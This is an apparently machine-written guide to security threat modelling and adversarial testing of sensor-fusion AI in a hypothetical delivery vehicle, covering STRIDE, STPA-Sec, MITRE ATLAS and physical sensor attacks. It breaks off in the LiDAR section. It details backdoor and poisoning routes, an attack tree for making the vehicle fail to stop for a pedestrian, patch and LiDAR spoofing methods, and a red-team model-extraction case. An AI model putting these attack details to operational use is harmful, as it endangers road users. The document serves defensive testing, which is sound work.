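# Security threat analysis and adversarial testing of AI systems that combine sensors, data fusion and machine learning, before deployment

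## How these systems work and what it means to attack one

Security threat analysis identifies how someone could deliberately make a system fail. Adversarial testing tries to cause those failures under controlled conditions before the system goes into service. Machines such as driverless vehicles, drones and military ground robots sense their surroundings through several instruments, merge the readings and act on the output of machine-learning models. Anyone who shares those surroundings can influence the readings, and this shapes both the analysis and the testing. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of attacks on road-vehicle perception, analysed 48 peer-reviewed studies from 2019 to 2025.

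A hypothetical driverless delivery vehicle travels at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). It carries a camera, a LiDAR (which measures distance with laser pulses), a radar, a satellite positioning receiver and an inertial unit (which measures the vehicle's acceleration and rotation). Its computer processes data ten times a second, so the vehicle moves one metre per cycle. The computer registers an obstacle when at least two of the three obstacle sensors (camera, LiDAR and radar) detect it.

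### From sensor signal to brakes

A pedestrian is standing in the vehicle's lane, 30 metres ahead. The camera records a flat colour image. The LiDAR emits infrared pulses and uses their reflections to build a point cloud, a set of points in three dimensions. The radar emits radio waves and derives range, angle and closing speed from the echoes. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025) rates cameras poor in rain and fog, LiDAR medium in rain and poor in fog, and radar high in both, though radar resolves much less detail.

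Next, in the detection step, a neural network turns the camera image into a list of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Separate software produces similar lists from the LiDAR point cloud and the radar echoes. Fusion then matches the lists. One common test, which Khan and colleagues describe, projects the LiDAR's box into the camera image and counts a match if the two boxes overlap by more than a set amount. On the delivery vehicle, two matching detections are enough.

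Fusion also produces a single estimate of where the pedestrian is. In the simplest case, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, work through, two sensors measure the same distance with independent errors, and the best estimate is an average in which the more precise sensor counts for more:

fused distance = (z₁σ₂² + z₂σ₁²) / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two readings and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard errors. Suppose the radar gives 30 metres with a standard error of 1 metre, and the camera gives 34 metres with a standard error of 3 metres. The fused distance is (30 × 9 + 34 × 1) / 10, or 30.4 metres, and its standard error is about 0.95 metres, smaller than that of either sensor. This gain depends on the errors being independent and each sensor being as precise as specified.

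A tracker then follows the pedestrian from cycle to cycle, usually with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the next measurement and uses the actual one to correct its estimate. The difference between the two is called the innovation. If the filter predicts 29.4 metres and the next reading is 29.7, the innovation is 0.3 metres. The filter scales the innovation by its expected spread, squares it, and discards the reading if the result exceeds a threshold. For a radar reading of range and bearing, according to Gammelli and colleagues, a threshold near 9.21 keeps 99 per cent of genuine readings if the filter's model of the noise is correct.

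Trackers also compensate for flickering detections. Many confirm an object only after detecting it in a set number of the last several frames, and if a confirmed object briefly goes undetected, they estimate its position from its last known motion. If the delivery vehicle's tracker required detections in three consecutive frames, it would confirm the pedestrian at 28 metres.

The planner needs the vehicle's own position, which it gets by combining satellite positioning with the inertial unit. It predicts where the pedestrian will go, chooses a path or a stop, and passes the decision to the controller that works the brakes. A vehicle moving at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs v²/2a metres to stop. With an assumed rate of 5 m/s², the delivery vehicle needs 10 metres, which leaves 18 metres, or 18 processing cycles, to spare. A detection error that lasts one cycle reduces that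 margin by a metre, and one that lasts two seconds uses up all of it.

Real machines are less orderly than this. Gammelli and colleagues describe a quadrotor drone that, each second, detects objects about 30 times, updates its three-dimensional map twice, plans 10 times and runs its flight controller 200 times. The modules still depend on one another in much the same order. Khan and colleagues point out that each module relies on the correctness of the one before it, so an error in perception can travel down the chain to the steering and brakes. The chain is also a loop, because once the vehicle brakes, its sensors measure a different scene.

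### Early, mid-level and late fusion

The delivery vehicle merges finished detections. Other designs merge their data sooner, and the point at which they do so determines how far one sensor's false data can spread before anything checks it against another sensor. Wei and colleagues express the options as different orderings of the same three operations. E extracts features, the numerical patterns that a network has learned to pick out of raw data. G merges. H turns features into an output, such as a list of obstacles. For raw data D₁ and D₂ from two sensors:

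- Early fusion is H(E(G(D₁, D₂))). In a common radar and camera design, software projects the radar points onto the camera image, and a single network processes the combined picture.
- Mid-level fusion is H(G(E(D₁), E(D₂))). BEVFusion, a 2023 system, extracts features from camera and LiDAR separately, lays both sets on a shared bird's-eye-view grid, and only then looks for objects.
- Late fusion is G(H(E(D₁)), H(E(D₂))). CLOCs, from 2020, takes the camera's two-dimensional detections and the LiDAR's three-dimensional ones and checks whether they are consistent in geometry and in kind.

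Early fusion needs an exact record of the sensors' relative positions and orientations. Mid-level fusion tolerates more error in that record, according to *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), while late fusion depends heavily on the accuracy of each sensor's own detector. Wei and colleagues call mid-level designs the most widely used, and *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds the same preference among recent camera-radar models.

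People use these labels less precisely than the formulas define them. In the camera and radar study, "late fusion" includes a model that joins features from two separate encoders, which would be mid-level fusion in the scheme above. A tester does better to ask exactly where the software combines the data than to rely on the name of the design.

### Kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the 2025 edition of a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks on machine-learning models by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive models, the kind that detect and classify objects, an attacker may target integrity (making the model give wrong outputs), availability (denying others timely use of it) or privacy (extracting information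 about the model or its training data). An availability attack can succeed without causing any wrong outputs. Some inputs make a network take longer to compute, which is a problem for the delivery vehicle because it has only a tenth of a second per cycle.

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. NIST calls this attack evasion, and it takes place after training, against a model in use. The attacker can change pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, or alter a physical object. Black and white stickers on a road sign, for example, have caused a classifier to misidentify the sign.

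Spoofing means giving a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real, for instance laser light that adds phantom points to a LiDAR's point cloud. Jamming only drowns out the real signal. Neither has an entry in the NIST index, because both act on the sensor and the taxonomy is about models. Khan and colleagues start from the vehicle, and they list signal spoofing and denial of service alongside adversarial patterns, physical objects and data poisoning. A list of threats to the delivery vehicle based on the NIST taxonomy alone would omit some of the most direct ones. A sensor attack can also be a model attack, because an attacker can choose a spoofed signal that works as an adversarial example on the network behind the sensor.

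Poisoning happens during training. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training samples; in model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters directly. Poisoning can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reproduces a well-known case from 2017 in which a model labelled a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the sign carried a yellow square. Ordinary accuracy tests are likely to miss a backdoor because their images do not contain the trigger. Backdoors are also harder for the attacker, who, as Vassilev and colleagues note, must control both the training data and what the model receives in use. To attack the delivery vehicle this way, someone would have to corrupt the training set and later put the trigger in the street.

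Model theft, which NIST calls model extraction, means learning a model's architecture or parameters, typically by sending it many queries and studying the answers. An attacker generally can't make an exact copy, but a substitute that performs similarly is often good enough. The theft is usually a step towards another attack. The attacker can use the substitute to search for adversarial examples in private, then try them on the original, since examples made for one model often work on another.

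### The parts of a threat model

All of these attacks are possible in principle, but no test programme can try every version of them. A threat model narrows the range of attacks to test by describing who the attacker is. It should specify the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget.

A statement of the attacker's goal is most useful when it names something the machine does. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), the attacker fixes a static camouflage pattern to a car to make a driverless vehicle behind it brake. The pattern shifts the position that vehicle's detector reports for the car, so the car appears to be cutting in. The threat model excludes sensor spoofing and software intrusion, so the results do not cover those attacks.

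Attacks are classified by how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, a black-box attacker has access only to its inputs and outputs, and gray-box covers everything in between. Vassilev and colleagues concede that white-box knowledge is a very strong assumption, but defend it as a way to test against the worst case. *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) argues that the assumption is also realistic, because an attacker can buy or rent the vehicle and reverse-engineer its perception software. That argument is stronger for a mass-market car than for a military robot.

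Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, doubt that real attackers would use attacks computed from a model's internals. They argue that someone with access to the computers can often get the same result more easily by ordinary hacking. A case in the NIST report gives them some support. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring instead of optimisation. A test plan therefore needs crude attacks as well as white-box tests, which are a sound way to find the worst case but don't reliably show which attacks will come first.

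Access describes what the attacker can reach. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) separates physical access (to objects near the vehicle or exposed sensors), remote access (to signals and communicated data) and privileged access (to stored data, software and model parameters). Budget covers money, equipment, skill and time, including computing time. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), the attacker controls one vehicle in a group that shares sensor data, and has to compute each piece of false data in under 50 milliseconds, half of the delivery vehicle's cycle. An attack that needs an hour of computation per frame fails under that threat model, even if it works on recorded data.

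One threat model for the delivery vehicle might describe an attacker who wants it to make an emergency stop at a chosen junction. The attacker has a substitute for the vehicle's camera model but knows nothing about its tracker or planner. They can place objects at the roadside but cannot touch the vehicle. They have one day and equipment that one person can carry. The attacks worth testing depend on each of these assumptions.

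### Security tests and reliability tests

Reliability tests also look for failures, and manufacturers of these machines run many of them. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025) distinguishes inherent risk, such as errors and implementation flaws, from adversarial risk, which comes from the deliberate acts of motivated people. The difference matters because an attacker searches for the worst input rather than leaving it to chance.

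Suppose each of the three obstacle sensors in the two-of-three rule misses the pedestrian in one cycle out of 100, independently of the others. The rule fails when at least two miss together, which happens with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 3 in 10,000. The vehicle therefore misses the pedestrian less than one-thirtieth as often as a single sensor would. But an attacker who can blind two sensors at once raises the probability of failure to 1 for as long as the attack lasts, and the figure of 3 in 10,000 doesn't measure how hard such an attack is.

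Natural conditions also violate the assumption that sensors fail independently. Fog weakens the camera and the LiDAR together. A competent reliability engineer measures how often fog occurs and tests in it, but an attacker can wait for a foggy morning. An attacker may be able to find and repeat at will a failure that random testing would produce once in a million trials.

A reliability test therefore gives a failure rate for the conditions it sampled, whereas a security test either finds a failure and records what it took to cause it, or shows that a particular team with a particular threat model did not find one. When the team finds no failure, the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly it searched.

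An attack on such a machine can succeed at two levels. It succeeds at the component level if it fools one part, for example by making an object detector give a wrong output. It has a system-level effect if the fooled part then causes the whole machine to do harm, for example by hitting someone, stopping in traffic or failing its mission. System-level effects need their own test, because trackers, other sensors and spare stopping distance can absorb a component's error as well as pass it on.

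## Mapping the system and listing where it can be attacked

A threat model describes an attacker. To work out what that attacker could do, a team also needs a map of the system and a list of its attack surface, meaning every point where an attacker can feed something into the system, change it or read from it. Software engineers call this work threat modelling. Infosecurity Magazine's *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them* traces it to four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong, what to do about that, and whether the work was good enough. The team answers the first question by mapping the system, and can then use the map to answer the second.

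### Drawing the map

The team starts by deciding what counts as part of the system. For the delivery vehicle, this should include the vehicle itself, the depot where technicians service it, the server that sends it new software and the computers on which engineers train its models. Satellites and other road users are outside the system, although its sensors constantly pick up signals from the satellites and the appearance of the road users. The team records what it leaves out and why. "Another company runs it" is a weak reason, because a map supplier's mistake or a break-in at its offices can still affect the vehicle.

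The team next draws a data-flow diagram, with boxes for programs, data stores and outside parties, and arrows for the data that moves between them. On the delivery vehicle, arrows run from the camera, LiDAR and radar to their detectors, then to fusion, the tracker, the planner and the brake controller. The diagram also includes the retraining loop, which is slower and easy to leave out. The vehicle records and uploads street images, a contractor labels them, engineers retrain the detector on them, and the update server sends the new model back. For each arrow, the team notes what data it carries, who can write to it and what the receiving program checks before using the data.

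The team then marks the trust boundaries, which are the places where data enters the system from outside or passes from a part the operator controls to one that trusts it. One is the point where the vehicle installs an update, and a digital signature can protect it. The camera lens is also a trust boundary, but a password can't protect it because the camera has to record whatever is in front of it.

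The team lists the system's assets, the things worth protecting, to establish what would count as harm. The delivery vehicle's assets include the safety of people nearby, the parcels, the ability to keep operating, the model's parameters, the recorded street images and the secret key the operator uses to sign updates. The team then asks what could go wrong at each boundary.

### DARPA's eight attack points

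Comparing the system map with a published diagram of a similar system is a good way to check for missing stages. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) contains one, drawn for a programme in which DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, attacks military AI systems to test them. The diagram shows data moving from several sensors through storage, training and packaging to a model running in the field, and it marks eight attack points. The examples here apply those attack points to the delivery vehicle.

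1. Manipulate the environment to poison training data. Someone who knows where the vehicles record street images places marked objects along those routes.
2. Manipulate the sensors directly, for instance with laser light aimed at the LiDAR.
3. Corrupt the feed from the sensors to the data pipeline. A device on the vehicle's internal network replaces genuine frames with false ones.
4. Enter the database and poison the data there. An intruder with a contractor's login changes the labels on stored images.
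5. Manipulate the model directly. An intruder edits the parameters in the stored model file, so a search of the training data finds nothing wrong.
6. Degrade the feed to the running model. Frames reach the detector late, or not at all.
7. Probe the model to extract information about it or to recreate its training data.
8. Add a backdoor trigger or an adversarial patch in operation, such as a printed pattern on a roadside hoarding.

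Poisoning through the environment, the database or the model file happens before the affected model goes into service, when nobody is yet testing the finished vehicle. The street is both a source of training data and the scene the finished model has to interpret. If the operator retrains on recordings from its own fleet, an attacker can plant a backdoor at a street corner and trigger it at the same corner months later.

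Bastian's programme includes only attacks that affect the AI, so it excludes ordinary computer intrusions and radio attacks with ordinary effects. That makes sense for research into a new kind of testing, but a delivery company can't exclude them, because an attacker could disable the brake controller over the network without affecting the AI. The diagram also has no labels for calibration files, clocks, maps or maintenance ports.

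### The supply chain and other parts that teams forget

Much of the delivery vehicle's software and data comes from other organisations. Microsoft's guidance *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) advises engineers to assume that an attacker has compromised both their training data and the company that provided it. One of its review questions is whether a team that found a bad record could trace it back to the moment it entered the dataset.

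MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Compromise* divides the supply-chain attack surface into hardware, data and its labels, software, and the model itself. OWASP, a software security non-profit, adds the services that host models in its *Development-time threats* guidance. It also warns that outside software running on engineers' computers can access and poison the training data.

Labelling contractors are easy to overlook because they never touch the vehicle. MITRE's *Data* describes an attacker who targets a private dataset by changing the labels an outside service produces. When labelling genuine images for the delivery vehicle, a dishonest labeller could leave out every pedestrian who carries a particular kind of bag.

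A pretrained model, which engineers download and adapt to save time, may contain a backdoor, and the file that holds it may contain ordinary malware. Smith and Ingram recount that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The files exploited a weakness in a common storage format that lets a file run code when someone loads it, and malicious models using the same weakness were still appearing in early 2025. Software packages carry a similar risk. In late 2022 attackers uploaded a malicious package to a public repository under the same name as a genuine component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. The standard installer downloaded the malicious package instead of the genuine one, and the package collected user names and system files from the machines it reached.

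Finished models are also exposed in storage. The security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 container registries (stores of packaged, ready-to-run software) open to the internet. Outsiders could write to about 70 per cent of them, so an attacker could have replaced a package without breaking in.

Engineers often shrink a model before they install it in a vehicle, for example by converting its parameters from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones. According to Smith and Ingram, researchers have shown that an attacker can give an object detector hidden behaviour that is triggered by the small changes this conversion makes to its parameters. The converted model therefore needs its own entry on the map and its own tests for poisoning.

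The update server combines all of these routes. A malicious update with a valid signature affects the whole fleet overnight, whereas a pattern on a hoarding affects only the vehicles that pass it. Maintenance ports reach fewer vehicles but give deep access. A technician's laptop may be able to read the model, change brake settings and load a new calibration file within a few minutes.

A calibration file records each sensor's position and direction. If someone changes the recorded direction of the delivery vehicle's LiDAR by one degree, the LiDAR's box around the pedestrian 30 metres away moves sideways by 30 × tan 1°, or about 0.52 metres, roughly the width of a person. Although both sensors are working perfectly, the camera's box and the LiDAR's box may then no longer overlap, in which case fusion treats them as two objects, each seen by only one sensor.

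Clocks matter for a similar reason. If the vehicle is moving at 10 metres per second, a timestamp that is wrong by a tenth of a second puts a stationary pedestrian one metre from their true position. If the vehicle takes its time from the satellite receiver, an attack on positioning can also affect the clock. A false map could mislead the vehicle even when every sensor and clock is correct. For example, it could move the edge of a lane so that the planner treats a pedestrian in the lane as safely outside it.

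### STRIDE, STPA-Sec and attack trees

With the map complete, the team needs an orderly way to ask what can go wrong. Three established methods approach this from different directions.

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created STRIDE in 1999, and Microsoft made it popular. The name is made from the initials of six kinds of threat, which the team considers for each element of the data-flow diagram:

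- Spoofing: a device on the internal network poses as the LiDAR. In STRIDE the word refers to a false identity rather than a false signal.
- Tampering: someone alters the calibration file.
- Repudiation: a technician loads a file, and no log can prove who did it.
- Information disclosure: a thief copies the detector's parameters from a stolen vehicle.
- Denial of service: a flood of network traffic delays the camera's frames.
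- Elevation of privilege: the program that unlocks the parcel compartment gains the right to send brake commands.

STRIDE suits a design whose programs and connections are already known. It is thorough, needs little training, and works well for update servers, networks and maintenance ports. But a diagram with 30 elements can lead to as many as 180 questions, and the answers don't show which threats an attacker could combine.

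The method works less well for attacks on the model. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it was designed for predictable software, in which a successful attack breaks some security property. When a printed pattern fools the camera's detector, nobody has impersonated the camera or altered its data, and the image is an accurate picture of the street. Marshall and colleagues compared a targeted misclassification to remote elevation of privilege, because the attacker gains control of the model, and a random one to a temporary denial of service. Those comparisons help a security engineer judge severity, but someone working through the six headings probably would not think of the printed pattern.

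STPA-Sec begins with harmful actions and works back to their causes. William Young and Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it in the early 2010s from a method for analysing accidents. The team names the losses it cannot accept, such as an injured pedestrian, and the dangerous states that lead to them. It draws the system as a set of control loops, in which the planner commands the brakes and the sensors report the result. It then examines each command for four kinds of fault. For the command to brake, these are:

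- The planner does not brake when a pedestrian is in the lane.
- It brakes when it should not, for instance at a junction with a lorry close behind.
- It brakes too late.
- It stops braking too soon. With braking at 5 m/s², a vehicle that releases its brakes after one second is still moving at 5 metres per second and needs another 2.5 metres to stop.

For each fault, the team asks what input would make the planner act that way and how an attacker could produce that input. For example, the planner would release the brakes early if its input showed that the pedestrian had gone. An attacker might cause this by hiding the pedestrian after braking has begun. Tests on single images would not cover this attack because it depends on timing.

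This approach suits machines that can cause harm by moving, and a team can use it before anyone has chosen the network or the ports. It finds dangerous situations that can arise even when every component works as specified. It takes more time and more knowledge of the vehicle's control system than STRIDE does, and it misses model theft unless the team lists that as a loss.

An attack tree takes a single outcome and breaks it down. The security researcher Bruce Schneier popularised the technique in 1999. The attacker's goal goes at the top, and each branch divides into the ways of achieving it. At some branches any one of the items below is enough, and at others the attacker needs several together. This tree covers the case in which the delivery vehicle fails to stop for a pedestrian in its lane:

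- Vehicle fails to stop (any one of the four branches below)
  - Fusion registers no obstacle (either of these)
    - Two of the three obstacle sensors miss the pedestrian
      - Camera: a printed pattern, blinding light, or a backdoor, which needs both a poisoned model and a trigger in the street
      - LiDAR: false laser signals that hide the pedestrian
      - Radar: jamming
    - The sensors detect the pedestrian, but their detections do not match (either of these)
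      - Altered calibration file
      - Shifted timestamps
  - The planner places the pedestrian outside its path (either of these)
    - False satellite position
    - Altered map
  - The planner reacts too late (either of these)
    - Inputs that slow the detector down
    - Flooded internal network
  - The brakes do not carry out the command (either of these)
    - Malicious software from the update server
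    - Brake settings changed through the maintenance port

The two-of-three rule protects only one part of this tree. To make the sensors miss the pedestrian, an attacker has to defeat two of them at once and keep them defeated for about 18 processing cycles, which is the time the vehicle has before it must brake. Most of the other routes need only one successful attack. Adding a fourth obstacle sensor would make the sensors harder to defeat but would not protect the update server.

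Attack trees are most useful for the few outcomes that worry a team most, since drawing one for every possible harm would take too long. The team can also write a cost or likelihood beside each item when ranking the threats. A tree contains only the attacks its authors thought of, so it works best after the team has used STRIDE and STPA-Sec to find some candidates.

### Known techniques from MITRE ATLAS

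Teams can also draw on attacks others have already carried out. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It groups techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's goal at each stage. Release 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, from reconnaissance to impact. Two are specific to AI: gaining access to a model, and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a substitute model. The other 14 come from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions, as CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* explains.

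ATLAS changes quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) reports 66 techniques and 33 case studies in the September 2025 release. CyberDefenders counted about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) says MITRE now issues a new version every month. A threat list should therefore state which release it uses.

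To apply the catalogue, a team works out what each tactic would look like against its own system. ATLAS's reconnaissance tactic includes searching a company's research papers for the design of its models, and the delivery company's engineers may well have published some. The model access tactic includes access to the physical place where a system collects its data. For the delivery vehicle that place is a public street, so every passer-by already has some access to the model. In attack staging, the attacker trains a substitute detector and uses it to design a pattern. In a 2020 case, Microsoft's red team, a group authorised to act as the attacker, combined several of these steps against one of the company's own models. The team sent the model enough queries to build a working copy, found inputs that the copy handled wrongly, and used them to make the original approve requests for computing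 resources that it should have refused.

Each technique also has a maturity rating. "Feasible" means it has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" means attackers have used it in a real incident. The July 2026 release rates gathering publicly available models and datasets as realized. PromptRiskDB, which republishes ATLAS entries, lists attacks through the physical environment as demonstrated. The ratings cover AI systems of every kind, so a technique rated realized because criminals used it against an online service may never have worked on a moving vehicle.

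ATLAS does not fully cover a machine like the delivery vehicle. Cunningham and Dotter describe recent work to extend its coverage of language models and AI agents, but the vehicle has neither. NIST (2026) released a new draft of the attack taxonomy for comment in November, and it also concentrates on agents. Tags in the ATLAS data help a team pick out techniques that apply to predictive models. ATT&CK is the better source for the update server and the depot's computers. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 227 techniques against company networks in ATT&CK's October 2026 release. Finding attacks on the sensors themselves requires a separate search of the research literature.

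### The delivery vehicle's attack surface

Together, the map and the three methods produce a list like this one.

| Point of attack | Access the attacker needs | What they could do | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street scene | A place at the roadside | Display a pattern or object that a detector misreads | Missed pedestrian or needless stop |
| LiDAR and radar receivers | A position within range of the vehicle | Send false laser or radio signals | Phantom or hidden obstacles |
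| Satellite receiver | Radio range | Spoof or jam the signal | Wrong position, and possibly wrong time |
| Internal network and sensor software | A compromised part or brief physical access | Replace or delay sensor data | False data that fusion accepts |
| Calibration file | Depot computer or update system | Change a sensor's recorded direction | Detections of one pedestrian fail to match |
| Clock | Satellite signal or internal network | Shift timestamps | Obstacles appear in the wrong place |
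| Map | Map supplier's systems | Move a lane edge or delete a crossing | Unsafe path with all sensors working |
| Training images and labels | Recorded routes or labelling contractor | Add triggers or change labels | Backdoor in the next model |
| Pretrained models and packages | Public repository | Upload a poisoned or malicious file | Backdoor, or intrusion into the training computers |
| Update server | Operator's network and signing key | Send altered software | Failure across the whole fleet |
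| Maintenance port | A few minutes at the depot | Copy the model or change settings | Model theft or weakened brakes |

The attacker at the junction, who can place objects at the roadside but cannot touch the vehicle, can reach only the points of attack in the first three rows and perhaps the clock. The other rows stay in the table because a depot employee or a criminal group would have different access. If the team deleted them, it would have to map the system again when it considered another attacker.

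### How a map goes wrong

Some maps show only the machine-learning model, a habit that research encourages. Bastian observed in 2025 that most academic work had ignored both physically realisable attacks and the full pipeline. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aims to provide something related that was also missing, a systematic account of how a sensor error passes through a vehicle's modules and leads to physical harm. If a map of the delivery vehicle showed only its camera detector, testers would try many altered images but no altered calibration file.

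The map needs one trust boundary where the signal enters a sensor, another around the sensor's own software and a third at the internal cable that carries its data. Some maps treat sensor data as trustworthy because it arrives on that cable. *What Would Trojans Do?* (Pajic, 2023) notes that engineers count a driverless vehicle's sensors among its trusted parts, even though they are highly open to attack. The study examined malicious code that quietly alters a sensor's output, and it assumed a realistic attacker who has only partial information and has to keep the data in a valid format. The cable shows which device sent the data, but not whether someone has changed the device's software or whether the light that entered the LiDAR came from its own laser. Digital signatures on the LiDAR's messages would stop an impostor on the network, but a genuine LiDAR would sign phantom points along with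 real ones.

Maps also go out of date. A new radar, a change of labelling contractor or a remote-control feature added after a year in service can open a route for attack that the original diagram doesn't show. A simple way to check the map is to trace a documented attack, such as the malicious PyTorch package, from the attacker to the brakes. If the team can't find where the attack would enter, the map is missing a part.

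## How attacks on cameras, LiDAR, radar and positioning work

Every sensor on the delivery vehicle converts a physical signal, such as light, radio waves or motion, into data. The software that uses the data treats the signal as having its usual cause. For instance, it treats a laser pulse returning to the LiDAR as a reflection from an object. An attacker who can produce the same signal in another way can make a sensor report something false even though the sensor is working as designed.

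### How a 2026 review classifies the attacks

Khan and colleagues sort the attacks in the 48 studies they reviewed into 20 methods. Two attacks count as separate methods if they differ in medium (flat patch, three-dimensional object or false signal), in the part of the perception software they target or in the physical principle they use. A sticker on a road sign and a false image projected onto the same sign are therefore different methods. The review also groups the methods into six classes: adversarial perturbations, objects designed to fool a model, ordinary objects placed where they mislead it, poisoned training data, denial of service, and signal spoofing.

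A tester can use the 20 methods as a checklist, but some are broad. For example, laser spoofing of LiDAR, which appears in eight of the studies, counts as one method even though it can add objects or hide them. Those two effects need separate tests.

Only 15 of the 48 studies include real-world testing, and even fewer cover a range of weather and lighting. The other 33 rely on simulators or recorded data, which Khan and colleagues attribute to cost, safety rules and lack of equipment. There is even less evidence of harm to a whole vehicle. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) narrowed 9,748 search results to 21 papers that showed system-level failures.

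In their review of 121 papers, Zhang and colleagues use two properties that help explain why laboratory attacks often fail on the road. Precision is how closely the attacker controls the error, and continuity is how reliably the error lasts from frame to frame. An attack that hides a pedestrian from the delivery vehicle needs high continuity, because the error has to last through most of the 18 cycles before the vehicle must brake.

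### Cameras

A camera image doesn't record distance, and nothing in it proves whether a shape is a solid object, a picture of one or a patch of projected light. The detector therefore relies on visual patterns it learned in training. An attacker can exploit this by changing the scene or disrupting how the camera captures it.

Printed patches need no electronics, but they work over a limited range. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested a patch designed to hide its wearer from pedestrian detectors, with 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle. The patch worked best from straight ahead at 1 to 1.5 metres. The delivery vehicle needs 10 metres to stop, so it should brake long before it gets that close. At 30 metres, the patch would fill 1/400 of the image area it fills at 1.5 metres.

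A patch that creates a false object can work at a more dangerous distance. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025), a poster that resembled part of the road surface made a camera-based detector report an obstacle that was not there. The poster worked best at 9 to 10 metres, because the camera might not capture all of it from closer and it took up too little of the image from farther away. A false obstacle at that distance would require the delivery vehicle to make an immediate emergency stop. The researchers also tested a printed poster physically, but they used a detector trained for their own camera, since detectors of this type depend on the camera's optics. The test shows that a printed poster can work, but not that it would fool another manufacturer's vehicle.

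Movement makes both kinds of patch less reliable because the camera's view of the printed pattern changes with distance, angle and light. Designers try to allow for this by optimising a patch over many simulated views, and a good physical test has to vary the same conditions. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) tested printed patches on and around parked and moving vehicles, in sun and shade. The researchers filmed them from about 40 metres up and from a drone at about 60 metres.

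Projected light lets an attacker switch a pattern on and off. According to Zhang and colleagues, one such attack used short bursts of projection to get past anomaly detection software. Projected light can also make a drone drift if it measures its own movement with a downward-facing camera, because the light creates features that appear stationary. This happens especially indoors or at low altitude. However, projectors work best in the dark.

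Infrared light is invisible to people but can register on a camera. Car cameras have filters that block most of it, so the attacker needs a much stronger source. Khan and colleagues note that humidity, dust and sunlight weaken and blur the pattern over 10 to 100 metres, while too much power saturates the camera's pixels and may destroy the pattern. They add that the attacker has to keep the light aimed at a moving target.

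Sound can blur a camera's image without changing the scene. Many cameras have a stabiliser that senses vibration and moves the lens or image sensor to compensate. Sound at the right pitch makes the stabiliser respond to motion that isn't happening. *Banshee* (2026) extends this to the gimbal, the motorised mount that steadies a drone's camera. The researchers used sound to push the gimbal in a chosen direction, which could make the drone's tracking software lose its target or switch to another one. They demonstrated the attack on a commercial drone. An earlier attack that used sound to cause detection errors was tested on a smartphone.

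Blurring the camera image is a crude attack, but it may be an important one. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* found that, in simulated tests of five models that combine camera and radar, blur and other changes to the camera image did far more damage than changes to the radar data. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack triggered by sound, in which a patch has no effect until sound also disturbs the camera, so testing the patch alone would not reveal the problem.

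A camera's main built-in defence is its infrared filter, which a strong enough infrared source can partly overcome. Zhang and colleagues list hardware defences for LiDAR, radar, satellite receivers and inertial units, but none for cameras. A printed patch reflects ordinary light, so the camera has no false signal to reject. Protection against patches has to come from the detector or from software that checks whether successive images are consistent.

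### LiDAR

A LiDAR sends out a laser pulse and times its return. Because the pulse travels to the object and back, the distance is

distance = speed of light × travel time / 2

A LiDAR calculates distance from the time its laser pulse takes to return. It processes the light it receives as its own, so an attacker can create false points by shining another laser into it. A pulse reflected by a pedestrian 30 metres away returns after about 200 billionths of a second. If a false pulse arrives after 100 billionths, the LiDAR records a point at 15 metres.

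To add an object, the attacker has to time each false pulse to match the LiDAR's scan, which requires knowing where the sensor is pointing at every moment. The same timing lets the attacker hide an object by moving its points somewhere harmless. A cruder method, which needs no synchronisation, is to flood the LiDAR with rapid pulses so that it records randomly scattered points in place of the real object.

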